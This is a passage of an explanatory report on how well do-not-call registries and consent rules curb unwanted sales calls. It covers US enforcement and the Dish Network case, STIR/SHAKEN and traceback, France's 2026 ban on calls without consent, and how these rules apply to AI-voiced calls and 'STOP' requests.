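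The best test would be to register some people at random and count everyone's calls. Ivan Png and Kenneth Khoo describe such a trial in *DNC Registry*, designed when Singapore launched its registry in January 2014. They planned to recruit about 120 students at the National University of Singapore and randomly assign each to register or stay off the list. Every student would log sales calls and texts online from December 2013 to May 2014. Registrations took effect on 1 March, so the researchers could compare how each group's calls changed after that date. Random assignment would avoid the main problem with ordinary surveys, which is that people who register may already have been getting more calls. Their description gives no results, and a trial with 120 students could have detected only a fairly large effect.

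Public surveys suggest that do-not-call registries reduced calls, but they don't prove it. Farbman wrote in 2005 that opinion polls in the United States showed the vast majority of registered people believed the list worked. Such answers depend on memory, and people who have just signed up for a service that promises fewer calls may be more likely to notice a quiet week. Still, so many people probably wouldn't report an improvement if nothing had changed.

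In Britain, a 2008 report by Brookmead, cited by the debt charity StepChange, found that registering with the Telephone Preference Service cut unwanted calls by about half. Later research by Ofcom, the communications regulator, put the reduction at about a third.

The registry may have become less effective even if honest companies kept obeying it. Suppose a household would normally get ten unwanted calls a month, five from companies that check the list and five from callers that don't. Registration stops half of them. If the callers that ignore the list then double their calls, registration still stops five, but that is only a third of the new total of fifteen. These numbers are invented to match the two British estimates, but there is some evidence that nuisance calls were increasing. StepChange also reports that customers of trueCall, which makes a call-blocking device, recorded about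 40% more nuisance calls over 18 months. People who buy a call blocker probably get more of these calls than average, so the figure may not apply to everyone.

### Did the calls move to other people?

A registry could reduce calls to the people on it and increase calls to everyone else. A call centre has a fixed number of staff, and if they can't ring half the numbers in a town, they have more time for the other half.

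*Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, by Khim-Yong Goh, Kai-Lung Hui and Ivan Png, uses the timing of the American launch to test for this effect. The FTC began to enforce the registry on 1 October 2003 for everyone who had signed up by 31 August. Before October, sellers had no legal reason to change whom they called. If they then redirected their calls, people who had not registered would get more of them, especially in places where many others had signed up early, and some of these people would then register too.

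The data fit this prediction. Places with 1% more registrations in the first wave had 3.1% more new registrations after enforcement began. The effect was stronger in larger markets and in those with more varied levels of education or more racial diversity. The researchers concluded from further tests that neither shared preferences nor people copying their neighbours explained the pattern.

Hui (2014), in *Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?*, explains why sellers might call people who haven't registered more often. The people who most dislike sales calls register first. Those who remain are more likely to buy, so each call to them is worth more. Hui concludes that a registry can help marketers, as long as they don't annoy the remaining people into registering too.

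This evidence is indirect because the study counted registrations, not calls. The start of enforcement was also national news, which may have reminded more people to register in places where the list was already popular. The tests make this explanation less likely but can't rule it out the way a record of actual calls could. The paper describes the shift in calls only as a possible explanation.

If calls did shift, they probably shifted towards people who were already disadvantaged. *Who Signed Up for the Do-Not-Call List?*, by Varian, Wallenberg and Woroch, matched registered phone numbers, with digits removed for privacy, to local population data and compared sign-up rates across counties. Rates were higher where people had higher incomes and more education, and lower where more residents were of Latino origin or lived in households that spoke little English. A survey reported in Chief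 Marketer's *Older and Wealthier Consumers Most Likely to Sign Up for DNC List* found a similar pattern for income. Half of all consumers planned to register, compared with 63% of those with household incomes above $60,000.

The county figures have at least two possible explanations. People in poorer areas may have known less about the registry, or they may have received fewer telemarketing calls and so had less reason to sign up. County averages also can't show which individuals registered.

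Whether machines would shift their approaches to other people in the same way depends on what limits the number of people they can approach. A robot on a pavement can talk to only one person or group at a time, so each refusal leaves it more time for everyone else. An AI agent that sends emails at almost no cost would probably write to everyone else anyway, so one person's opt-out would not add much to another person's inbox.

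### Honest sellers and fraudsters

The registry very probably reduced calls from companies that obey the law. The British estimates and the surveys both suggest this. The American study of displaced calls is also based on the assumption that sellers stopped calling the first people to register, since otherwise they would have had no calls to redirect. In fiscal 2025, 1,834 organisations paid a total of $17.7 million for access to the list, and a company that planned to ignore it would have little reason to pay. None of this evidence gives a reliable estimate of the percentage reduction in the United States.

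The list does not stop fraudsters, because someone willing to impersonate a tax office will also ignore a rule about whom to ring. Internet calls are cheap and can come from anywhere in the world, and callers can use automatic diallers to make huge numbers of them and fake the number on the screen. The FTC reports that imposters were among the most common subjects of complaint in fiscal 2025, along with offers to reduce debt and calls about medical matters.

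The complaint figures, though flawed, fit this division. In fiscal 2025, 61% of complaints were about robocalls, which sellers can't make without written permission, even to people who have never registered. The registry matters mainly for live sales calls, which accounted for about 31%. Between 2021 and 2025, robocall complaints fell by 53% and live-call complaints by 27%. If the registry had caused the overall fall, live-call complaints should have fallen the most. The FTC partly credits its actions against internet phone companies that carry illegal calls, and call blocking probably helped too.

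Registering can still help against callers who ignore the list, because it makes them easier to recognise. In the invented British household, five of the ten unwanted calls came from companies that check the list. Those five stop once the household registers, leaving only the five from callers that don't check. Charities, pollsters and firms calling their recent customers may still ring lawfully, but if a stranger calls a registered number to sell something, there is a good chance the call is illegal, so the person who answers has good reason to hang up.

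## What happens to callers who ignore the registry?

Hanging up ends one call, but the company can call the next number a second later. To stop it, American law relies on penalties that three kinds of enforcer can seek.

The FTC sues companies that break its telemarketing rule, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, fines those that break the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can sue under the same Act and often under state law. Someone on the registry who gets more than one illegal sales call within 12 months can also sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

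### Penalties ordered and money collected

Since 2003 the FTC has filed 173 lawsuits against 570 companies and 449 individuals and collected nearly $400 million. It averages about eight lawsuits a year, while the United States receives tens of billions of robocalls annually.

In the registry's first ten years, courts ordered violators to pay $855 million, including $118 million in civil penalties, according to a summary of an FTC report by the law firm Jibrael Law. By about the end of 2020, after 17 years, the FTC had recovered about a third of that amount, with $178 million in penalties and $112 million in restitution and surrendered profits, according to its *Enforcement of the Do Not Call Registry*.

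The FCC has even more trouble collecting fines, because it can't sue for them itself and must refer unpaid ones to the Justice Department. Between January 2018 and November 2023, it referred nine cases, and the department actively pursued two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). In 2023, neither agency collected any of the penalties that the FCC imposed that year.

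An FCC fine can do little by itself, as a Supreme Court ruling confirmed in June 2026. AT&T and Verizon had challenged fines in a privacy case, arguing that the FCC's procedure denied them a jury trial. The court ruled 8–1 for the FCC because a company doesn't have to pay until the Justice Department sues, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026). A company can therefore ignore the fine if the department never sues.

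The Justice Department often can't find the callers, or decides that other cases matter more. Some of those it finds can't pay. Its 2024 settlement with a company that had facilitated billions of illegal robocalls included a $10 million penalty, but the government suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it.

### The Dish Network case

Dish Network, a satellite television company, was a much easier target because it had a known address and large profits. It sold subscriptions through its own telemarketers, outside vendors and independent retailers. About 50 of these retailers made sales calls nationwide, according to Bloomberg Law's *DISH Liable for Robocalls But Wins Redo of $280 Million Award* (2020), and Dish then completed the sales.

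The federal government and four states (California, Illinois, North Carolina and Ohio) sued Dish in 2009 for calling people on the registry, among other violations. The case went to trial in 2016. In June 2017 a federal court in Illinois found Dish responsible for at least 66 million illegal calls and ordered it to pay $280 million and follow detailed compliance requirements.

Dish appealed, and in March 2020 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the company was liable even for its retailers' calls. But it rejected the trial judge's method of setting the award, which was to take 20% of a year's profits, as MS Law Group recounts. The appeals court wanted her to start with the harm the calls had caused and then apply a multiplier. The award came to about $4 per violation. The court suggested that this amount would be proper if each call had done $1 of harm, according to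 General Counsel News' *Seventh Circuit Court Of Appeal (Mostly) Affirms Judgment Against Dish*.

Dish settled for $210 million in December 2020, eleven years after the case began, with $126 million going to the federal government and $84 million to the states. That was about $3.18 per call. At $500 per call, Dish would have owed $33 billion. The compliance requirements stayed in force (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2020).

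The federal share of Dish's penalty, $126 million, was more than all earlier violators of the FTC's telemarketing rule had paid in penalties combined, according to the National Law Review. The $178 million in penalties that the FTC recovered must therefore include it. Without Dish, the agency had by then recovered about $164 million, including restitution, less than a fifth of what courts had ordered in the first decade.

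### When does a penalty deter?

Testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2018 put the cost of a robocall at a penny. Suppose that a call costs $0.01 and earns $0.02 on average, because an occasional sale pays for thousands of failed calls. The caller then gains $0.01 per call. A penalty cancels this gain if the size of the penalty, multiplied by the share of calls that lead to one, is at least $0.01:

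- A $500 penalty deters if enforcers punish at least 1 call in 50,000.
- A $50,000 penalty deters if they punish at least 1 call in 5 million.

These thresholds are low for a company that people can identify. A company that earns a cent per call gains $50,000 from 5 million illegal calls, and loses all of it if just 100 people successfully claim $500 each. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people, could cost it far more. Dish's penalty of $3.18 per call would also deter such a company if it thought it had a 1 in 300 chance of paying it. But Dish's own calls may well have earned more than a cent each, and a penalty deters less when it arrives eleven years later.

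If nobody can trace the caller, no calls are punished, so raising the penalty from $500 to $50,000 makes no difference. A caller with few assets is almost as hard to deter. Suppose a company keeps $20,000 in the bank and its owners withdraw the profits as they come in. After 2 million calls, the owners have made $20,000, which is as much as the company can lose. Further calls increase their profit but not the amount a court can take from the company.

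Automation makes deterrence harder by lowering the cost per contact. If the cost falls from $0.01 to $0.001 and a call still earns $0.02, the gain per call nearly doubles, from $0.01 to $0.019. To cancel that gain with a $500 penalty, enforcers must punish about 1 call in 26,000 instead of 1 in 50,000.

Cheaper calls also make it profitable to contact people who are less likely to buy. If this increases the number of calls tenfold and enforcers still punish the same number, the share they punish falls from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500,000. Identifiable companies have some reason to limit their calls because they can owe a penalty for every extra one, but hidden callers don't.

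### Finding the caller

Callers often hide by spoofing, or displaying a false number on the recipient's phone. Fraudsters may choose a local number, or one that belongs to a bank or government agency. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 bans spoofing intended to defraud or harm people. It allows honest uses, such as a doctor calling from a personal phone but displaying the office number, so phone companies can't assume that every altered number is illegal.

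Since 2021, federal rules have required large phone companies to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which checks whether the displayed number is genuine. Smaller companies had to follow later. The system works as follows:

1. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call, with one of three levels of trust. "Full" means that it knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. "Partial" means that it knows only the customer. "Gateway" means that it can't verify the call, often because the call came from another network.
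2. The signature travels with the call through the other companies on the route.
3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and uses the level of trust to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

A full signature doesn't mean the caller is honest, because a fraudster can use a number legitimately and still lie to whoever answers. The system also works only on networks that use internet technology, and only about 45% of call traffic carries a full signature. Even when a call looks suspicious, the recipient's phone company may hesitate to block it, because lawful callers get upset when it mislabels them. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), an advocacy group, believes many scam calls get through partly for this reason.

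Phone companies can also trace a call after it has happened, in a process called traceback. For example, if many people complain about the same fake bank call, the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, asks the company that delivered the call which company passed it on. It then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the one that served the caller or can trace the call no further. The caller's phone company must investigate and stop any illegal calls, if necessary by closing the caller's account.

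Every phone company must answer a traceback request within 24 hours. The FCC can remove companies that don't cooperate from its Robocall Mitigation Database, where they must describe what they do to prevent illegal calls. Other phone companies must refuse calls sent directly by an unlisted company, so removal effectively puts a company out of business. The FCC can remove a company without finding the original caller or waiting for the Justice Department to collect a fine.

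The FCC has used this power widely. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,300 phone companies. On 13 November 2026 it removed eight more that had ignored requests for information about suspected illegal calls, and gave other phone companies two days to block their traffic (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*).

A joint task force of 51 state attorneys general has also sent warning letters to dozens of phone companies, and 13 of those companies were later removed from the database, according to the National Law Review's *Don't Leave Your Robocall Obligations Behind in 2026!* (2026).

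Phone companies that carry illegal calls can face fines too. Lingo Telecom transmitted spoofed robocalls that used an AI-cloned voice, and in 2024 it agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more thoroughly. Unlike many robocallers, Lingo was a known business that regulators could hold to an agreement.

### Did this work better than fines?

Weak evidence somewhat favours the measures aimed at phone companies. The Congressional Research Service reports that STIR/SHAKEN has been credited with a fall of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but warns that its effect on the total number of robocalls is hard to isolate. Complaints about robocalls had been falling since fiscal 2017, four years before the first phone companies had to use the system, so something else must explain the start of that decline.

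The mass removals of August 2025 offer another rough test. YouMail's estimates of monthly robocalls, reported by the compliance vendor Gryphon AI (2026), fell at least 13% from July 2025 to a low in October. That fits the idea that cutting off phone companies reduced calls. But by July 2026 the volume had climbed back to 4.35 billion, more than 15% above the low. About half of those calls were telemarketing or scams, and the rest were mostly notifications and payment reminders. The total for the latest 12 months was still the lowest since September 2022, so some of the improvement may have lasted.

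Some callers may have switched to text messages, which STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. Blocking calls gives callers a reason to text instead, though automated texts might have grown that fast anyway.

A removed phone company could also return under a new name. The FCC has found "malfeasance by bad actors" in some database filings, and in January 2026 it raised the base fine for false information from $3,000 to $10,000, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FCC strengthens Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). A bill that passed the Senate in August 2026 would require phone companies to post a $100,000 bond before joining the database. This would discourage people from repeatedly setting up throwaway companies, but a caller who gains a cent per call earns $100,000 from 10 million calls. The 2018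 Senate testimony described callers making tens of millions of calls in a day, so the bond would need to be combined with quick tracing.

### Do private lawsuits help?

Private lawsuits are far more common than government ones. *TCPA Litigation Trends* (2026), by PossibleNOW, which sells compliance services to telemarketers, counts 2,628 suits under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 2025, up 60% from the year before. That is about 15 times as many as the FTC has filed since 2003, although the count includes claims unrelated to the registry.

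Critics argue that many of these suits make money for professional plaintiffs and do little for the public. PossibleNOW counted 397 people who sued more than once in 2025. They were about a quarter of plaintiffs but brought 54% of the cases, and one lawyer handled 530 cases. Waguespack (2025) told a House subcommittee that private suits "continue to fuel abusive litigation against American businesses" and asked the Justice Department to make illegal robocalls a priority instead. Because damages grow with each call or text, a business may pay to settle even a weak claim.

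Some suits look doubtful. In a Florida case, a woman on the registry sued over 31 telemarketing calls, but during one of them she gave her insurance details and enrolled in a health plan. The company countersued for fraud, and in July 2026 a court let the fraud claim proceed. The ruling doesn't prove that she deceived anyone, but the case shows why companies keep careful records of consent.

Defenders of private suits reply that the companies are to blame. The Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony on HR 946* (2019) argues that major corporations contribute significantly to the robocall problem and then complain about a crisis "of their own creation". Saunders, of the National Consumer Law Center, pointed to dozens of cases against corporations, including one over 75 million prerecorded calls to sell home security systems. *Zavareei Statement Before Subcommittee on Constitution and Civil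 Justice* (2017) calls private enforcement one of the only protections against businesses bombarding people's mobile phones.

The FTC files only about eight lawsuits a year, which supports the defenders of private lawsuits. A company that made a few million illegal calls would have little to fear if its victims couldn't sue. Repeat plaintiffs aren't necessarily abusing the system, since a person who gets illegal calls from 20 companies has 20 valid claims. But lawyers have good reason to sue companies that are easy to find and able to pay, so private suits add to the pressure on businesses like Dish and do almost nothing about the hidden callers who ignore every other rule.

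### The Supreme Court reopens old questions

Private suits also depend on how courts interpret the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, and their interpretations have become harder to predict. Federal appeals courts in much of the country used to require trial judges to follow the FCC's interpretation of it. The FCC treated text messages as calls, so people on the registry could sue over unwanted texts.

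On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court ended that requirement in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson. It ruled 6–3 that trial courts must interpret the law themselves while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. Companies could now reargue points that had seemed settled for years.

In a case about home sleep tests, the plaintiffs said Blackstone Medical Services kept sending people marketing messages after they had replied "STOP" or joined the registry, according to Squire Patton Boggs. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled that the plaintiffs couldn't sue over the texts under the registry provision, because it gives that right only to someone who has received more than one "telephone call".

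Foley & Lardner's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. In 1991, a telephone call meant communication by sound. Neighbouring parts of the Act refer to "a telephone call or message", which suggests that Congress distinguished calls from messages. Congress also left the registry provision unchanged when it added text messages to another part of the Act in 2018.

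Earlier in 2026, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that a text does count as a "call" under the Act's separate ban on autodialled and prerecorded calls. It reasoned that an incoming text intrudes on privacy much as a ringing phone does. The two rulings concern different provisions, so both could stand, but the Supreme Court may eventually have to settle the matter.

The Seventh Circuit's decision removes one group of enforcers in the states where it applies, so a company there risks less by sending the same messages. The decision doesn't make it lawful to text people on the registry, and it doesn't affect state laws, many of which explicitly cover texts.

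The National Consumer Law Center (2026) says that courts can now reconsider, among other questions, whether remedies for do-not-call violations apply to mobile phones at all. If courts decide that they don't, people whose only phone is a mobile could still register it but couldn't use those remedies when a company ignored the list.

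## What changed where callers must ask for consent first?

Until 11 August 2026, French law handled live sales calls much as American law does. Households could put their numbers on a national do-not-call list called Bloctel, and companies could call everyone else. That day, France closed the list and banned sales calls to anyone who had not agreed to them beforehand, with a few exceptions. The change allows a comparison of opt-out and opt-in rules in one country, though the early complaint figures are easy to misread.

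### How Bloctel worked and why it failed

Bloctel, France's do-not-call registry, opened on 1 June 2016. A person could list up to ten numbers for free. American sellers download their country's registry and remove the listed numbers from their call files themselves, but French sellers had to send their files to Consoprotec, the company that ran Bloctel, to have the numbers removed. Regular telemarketers had to do this every month, and other companies before each campaign.

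By November 2024, the Bloctel list held 6.2 million people and 12.4 million numbers, according to Richard (2024) in a report to the French Senate, *Rapport sur la proposition de loi visant à interdire le démarchage téléphonique*. After eight years, it covered 9% of the population and about 10% of phone lines, a far smaller share than the American registry reached in two. Only 2,430 companies subscribed, which Lecamp (2025), in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi pour un démarchage téléphonique consenti*, considered low for the size of the industry. A telemarketer that never submitted its files could not know who had opted out.

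Penalties were low but rising. The consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, issued 76 fines worth €1.14 million in 2019 and 198 worth €4.4 million in 2023. The average fine in 2023 was about €22,000, when the maximum for a company was €375,000. Lecamp reports that nearly 60% of the 5,300 businesses inspected that year were breaking the rules. If the 198 fines came from those inspections, the authority fined about one offender in 16.

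Officials told the Senate that they struggled to punish companies abroad that ordered the calls and to trace callers who displayed someone else's number. They also had far too few investigators for the volume of calls and complaints. A 2020 law required phone companies to cut off calls whose displayed number they could not authenticate, but the system started in October 2024, more than a year late, and at first covered only landlines.

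Richard concluded that the nuisance came less from gaps in the law than from rogue companies that deliberately evaded it. This weakens the case for changing the default, because a company that ignored Bloctel is unlikely to start asking for consent.

French law required prior consent for marketing texts, emails and fully automated calls long before it did so for calls by human sellers, yet marketing texts remained common. Que Choisir's *Démarchage téléphonique* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 998 people in which 38% said they received sales calls on their mobile every day, and the figures for texts were little better.

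### From one list to many separate consents

The bill that began the reform would have replaced Bloctel, a list of people who refuse sales calls, with a national list of people willing to receive them. The Senate's law committee declined to adopt the new list because European data protection law requires consent to be specific, and people who signed up would be agreeing to calls from anyone about anything. The committee also expected very few people to sign up, which would have threatened the companies that obeyed the law. Outsourced call centres employed between 29,000 and 40,000 people, although many of them also did work other than selling.

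Senators then dropped the list and let each company collect consent for itself. Service Public's *Door-to-door telephone calls* (2025) explains that the ban passed as part of a law against fraud in public aid schemes, dated 30 June 2025, which gave companies about a year to change their methods. Lawmakers chose 11 August 2026 for the ban to start because Consoprotec's contract to run Bloctel ended then.

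Service Public's *Forbidden telephone canvassing* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- The person must agree by a clear positive act, after learning what kinds of goods or services the calls will be about. A box that the company has already ticked does not count.
- Consent lasts for a year at most and cannot renew itself.
- The person can withdraw it at any time, and saying so aloud is enough.
- The company has to prove that it obtained consent properly.
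- A contract that results from an illegal call is invalid.

A company may still call a customer about a current contract without separate consent, for instance to offer an improvement to the service. Énergie-Info's *Interdiction du démarchage téléphonique* (2026) warns that sellers could abuse this by using a call "linked" to the contract to push a new offer. Newspapers and magazines may still sell subscriptions by phone. The ban covers only commercial calls, so it doesn't stop pollsters or charities. Some sellers were already posing as pollsters to get around Bloctel.

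The burden of proof may matter as much as the new default. An investigator who finds a company making sales calls can now ask for its record of consent, and a company without one has to rely on an exception. Under Bloctel, companies in most industries could lawfully make sales calls to around nine lines in ten, so a call alone did not show that a company had broken the rules.

However, people lost the ability to refuse every company at once. Someone who has carelessly ticked boxes on a dozen websites must now withdraw consent from each company, and no central record lists them. The one-year limit helps, since consents she has forgotten eventually expire.

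### Did the calls stop?

A 28-year-old man in Rouen who tracked sales calls in a spreadsheet received none from 11 to 15 August and then 49 in less than three weeks, according to *16 000 signalements en un mois* (Chekiri, 2026). He said that when he asked callers to delete his number, they rang back two or three hours later from a different one.

SignalConso, the government's consumer complaints site, received 16,000 complaints about sales calls in the first month of the ban, which Chekiri describes as double the earlier average. By late October the press was citing 43,000 complaints for August and September together. Yaktu's *Démarchage téléphonique* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of reports by France Bleu and Midi Libre, attributes this figure to the DGCCRF and says it covers complaints to "government platforms", so it may include complaints made outside SignalConso.

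The authority's own annual counts, in the DGCCRF's *Rapport d'activité 2025*, cover SignalConso alone. They make the new figures look alarming until complaints made through Bloctel, which had its own complaint form, are set beside them:

| Period | Where people complained | Complaints | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | SignalConso | 27,974 | 2,300 |
| 2023 | Bloctel | 243,000 | 20,300 |
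| 2024 | SignalConso | 51,870 | 4,300 |
| 2024, to early November | Bloctel | 171,136 | about 17,000 |
| 2025 | SignalConso | 113,926 | 9,500 |
| First month of the ban | SignalConso | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| August and September 2026 | Government platforms | 43,000 | 21,500 |

Complaints after the ban were more than double SignalConso's average for 2025, but Bloctel's form had disappeared along with the list, so people who would have used it had to go elsewhere. In 2024 the two services together received about 21,400 complaints a month, almost exactly the rate after the ban. Some people may have complained to both, so the match could be partly luck, but counting Bloctel's complaints still removes most of the apparent increase.

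Complaints to SignalConso were also rising before the reform, by 85% in 2024 and 120% in 2025. Even without the reform, another year of growth at either rate would have brought the monthly average for 2026 to about 17,600 or 20,900 complaints.

The two press figures are also hard to reconcile. If people filed 16,000 complaints in the ban's first month, they must have filed 27,000 in the other four weeks or so of August and September, including some days before the ban started. Either complaints rose sharply in the second half of September, or the larger figure includes platforms that the smaller one leaves out.

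The DGCCRF warned that more complaints need not mean more calls. Complaints could have risen even while calls fell, because the reform was in the news and gave people on the 90% of lines that had never been on Bloctel a much simpler reason to complain. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that the calls nearly stopped. Repeating the October 2025 survey would be a better test, because it asked people how often they received calls and so did not depend on whether they complained.

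It is not clear that enforcement has caught up with the new law. *Démarchage téléphonique* (Loupia, 2026) describes a company that made 3,377 calls about energy renovation, a field in which French law had banned cold calls since 2020. The company was fined €75 per call, or about €253,000 in total, which is much more per call than Dish Network paid in the United States. Identifiable companies have good reason to avoid a fine like that. But the case concerned the older ban, so it is weak evidence of how the authority will enforce the new one.

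On 25 November 2026 three members of parliament met the DGCCRF and the minister's staff to complain that companies were still ignoring the ban. One was Pascal Lecamp, who had steered the bill through committee. Another, Delphine Batho, blamed the government for providing too few resources and wanted to explore technical ways to disable the numbers that illegal callers use (Musset 2026, *Démarchage téléphonique*). Disabling numbers resembles the American practice of cutting off phone companies, and it fits the Senate's diagnosis better than another change to the consent rules would.

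### The ruling that affects machines more than people

A few weeks before the ban began, France's Constitutional Council struck down part of the system of penalties for unwanted marketing. Hogan Lovells' *The constitutional censure of the cumulative enforcement regime of Article L. 34-5* shows that the ruling concerned a separate article on electronic marketing, which covers emails, texts and fully automated calls. The rules on sales calls by humans are in the consumer code. The Connexion's *Is the end of cold calling in France finally in sight?* nevertheless presents the ruling as a blow to the enforcement of the new ban.

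The case began in 2024, when the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the phone company Orange €50 million for showing advertisements among users' emails without consent. Orange objected that the CNIL, the DGCCRF and the telecoms regulator could each punish the same conduct under the same article. On 25 June 2026 the Council agreed that this was unconstitutional, because all three penalties protected the same interest, people's privacy. Orange's fine survived this challenge because the Council did not let companies use the ruling against earlier decisions.

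The ban on electronic marketing without consent remains in force, and the Council left the penalties in place until 31 October 2027 to give parliament time to replace them. Until then, the first authority to open a case blocks the other two, so the maximum fine depends on which one acts first. The DGCCRF can fine a company up to €375,000, while the CNIL's fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. If parliament misses the deadline, all three authorities lose their power to impose fines under that article.

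An AI system that dials a number and conducts the whole conversation appears to fall under the electronic marketing article, because no human caller takes part. If so, a missed deadline might end the penalties for AI sales calls but would leave those for human sales calls in force.

### Longer experience in Germany and the Netherlands

Germany has explicitly required consent for sales calls to consumers since 2004, so its record extends well beyond the initial publicity. The Federal Network Agency, which can fine illegal callers up to €300,000, handles complaints. These peaked at about 79,700 in 2021, 17 years after the rule began, then fell to about 64,700 in 2022 and 34,700 in 2023.

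Callers needed prior consent throughout, so that rule can't explain the peak or the fall in complaints. In October 2021, Germany began requiring companies to document each consent and keep the record for five years. This may have helped, because it makes it harder to invent consent after a complaint arrives. But call blocking and changes in people's willingness to complain could also have caused some of the decline.

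The Netherlands switched from a do-not-call registry to prior consent on 1 July 2021. Companies could still call their existing customers, but the Dutch government later moved to abolish that exception. The French exception is narrower because it covers only calls about a current contract.

Neither country's experience shows that requiring prior consent gets rid of unwanted calls. The requirement probably works much like a very large do-not-call registry, since honest companies leave almost everyone alone and investigators have an easier case against the rest. It does little about callers investigators can't find.

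### American consent rules for artificial voices

In the United States, a human may make a sales call to anyone who has not refused such calls. But the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires prior consent for calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" if they are made to mobile phones or are sales calls to homes.

Congress wrote those words long before software could hold a conversation. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The calls led to Lingo Telecom's $1 million settlement. On 8 February the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act, so callers need consent to use them, as they do for recordings. Courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading, but a synthetic voice seems clearly to be an artificial one.

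The Act separately restricts autodialed calls and texts to mobile phones, but the courts have narrowed that restriction. Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account, kept receiving text alerts about logins to one. In Facebook v. Duguid (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, holding that equipment is an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. A system that only contacts people on a stored list generally does not qualify.

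The autodialer rule probably wouldn't cover an AI agent that researches people and decides whom to text, because the agent isn't choosing numbers at random. If the same agent phones them with a synthetic voice, it needs their consent. The registry may still protect people from its sales texts, although the Seventh Circuit has ruled that they can't sue over texts under the registry provision.

Consent can be almost meaningless, as when prize websites collect it for hundreds of companies at once. In December 2023 the FCC adopted a rule that would have required people to agree to calls from each seller separately, and only to calls related to the website where they agreed. The rule was due to start on 27 January 2025.

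Three days before that date, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in a case brought by an insurance marketing group. The court reasoned that Congress had required "prior express consent", and that in the ordinary sense of those words a person can consent to calls from many companies at once. It concluded that the FCC had no power to demand more. A visitor who wants one insurance quote can therefore still consent to calls from a long list of companies, provided that the website obtains consent clearly enough. The French conditions would make this harder, because under them consent must be specific and expires within a year.

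### How much should "stop" cover?

A person who has agreed to receive messages needs a way to change her mind, which requires a rule about what her refusal covers. Suppose a bank's customer receives loan offers, payment reminders and fraud warnings, and replies "STOP" to a loan offer. She might want no more loan offers, or no more contact from the bank at all.

In 2024 the FCC adopted rules that let people revoke consent in any reasonable way and gave companies ten business days to honor each request. Most of the rules took effect in April 2025. Under the most disputed part, known as "revoke all", replying "STOP" to one kind of message would end all robocalls and automated texts from that company that require consent, even on unrelated subjects. The FCC postponed this part twice, first to April 2026 and then to January 2027.

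Banks gave two main reasons for wanting the delay. Their departments often use separate messaging systems, so a "STOP" sent to the mortgage team may never reach the credit card team without expensive changes. The banks also worried that customers tired of advertisements would accidentally cut off messages they needed, such as low-balance alerts.

The first reason justifies some delay but not a permanent exemption. The bank chose to divide its systems that way, and its customer can't be expected to know which department sent a text. The second reason is more serious, because a missed warning could harm her far more than an unwanted advertisement. But the 2024 rules deal with part of it. Some urgent messages, including certain fraud alerts, don't require consent, so replying "STOP" to an advertisement doesn't end them. The bank may also send one text to confirm the request and ask whether she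 meant to stop everything. If she doesn't answer, it must assume she did.

Consumer groups argue that a person shouldn't have to refuse the same company repeatedly. If a bank sends six kinds of messages and each "STOP" covers only one, a customer can't refuse them all until she has received one of each. Americans had the same problem across companies in the 1990s, when company-specific lists made them refuse each caller separately.

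A September 2026 FCC draft covers how people may refuse and how much a refusal covers. It would let a company name the only way people can revoke consent. A draft binds nobody until the commissioners adopt it.

Companies have a reasonable case for a standard method of revoking consent. Software easily recognises the word "STOP", but it may miss a polite sentence, a voicemail or a remark to a cashier, and each missed request can lead to a claim for $500 or more. Some plaintiffs might word their requests strangely in order to collect damages. Consumer groups worry that a company would choose a method few people find or finish, such as a web form behind a login. A customer who plainly told the caller to stop would then not have revoked consent.

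The companies' argument is also getting weaker as software gets better at understanding language. A texting system in 2015 could fail to understand "please don't message me again". An AI agent that can discuss mortgage rates can understand that sentence, so its operator has little excuse for demanding a particular keyword. France already accepts a spoken withdrawal. A fair compromise would let companies advertise one easy method and presume that it works, but still require them to honor any other refusal that their staff or software understood.

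## Why did Do Not Track fail, and has its successor done better?

Do Not Track (DNT), which dates from 2009, is a signal that a web browser sends with each page request, asking the website not to follow the user around the web. Unlike a "STOP" reply, which a customer can send only after a company has texted her, DNT states the refusal in advance. Most companies ignored it. Global Privacy Control (GPC), proposed in 2020, works in nearly the same way, but several American states require companies to obey it. Both signals concern the tracking and trading of data, so neither would stop a sales call, but they show what happens when one machine sends a refusal to another, with and without a law requiring compliance.

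Suppose a man reads an article about knee pain on a newspaper's website. His browser requests the page by sending the newspaper's server a few lines of text that he never sees. The page contains code from advertising companies, so the browser contacts their servers too. Those companies have code on many other sites and can recognise his browser there, often by a cookie, a small file that stores an identifying number. He may then see an advert for knee supports on a recipe site.

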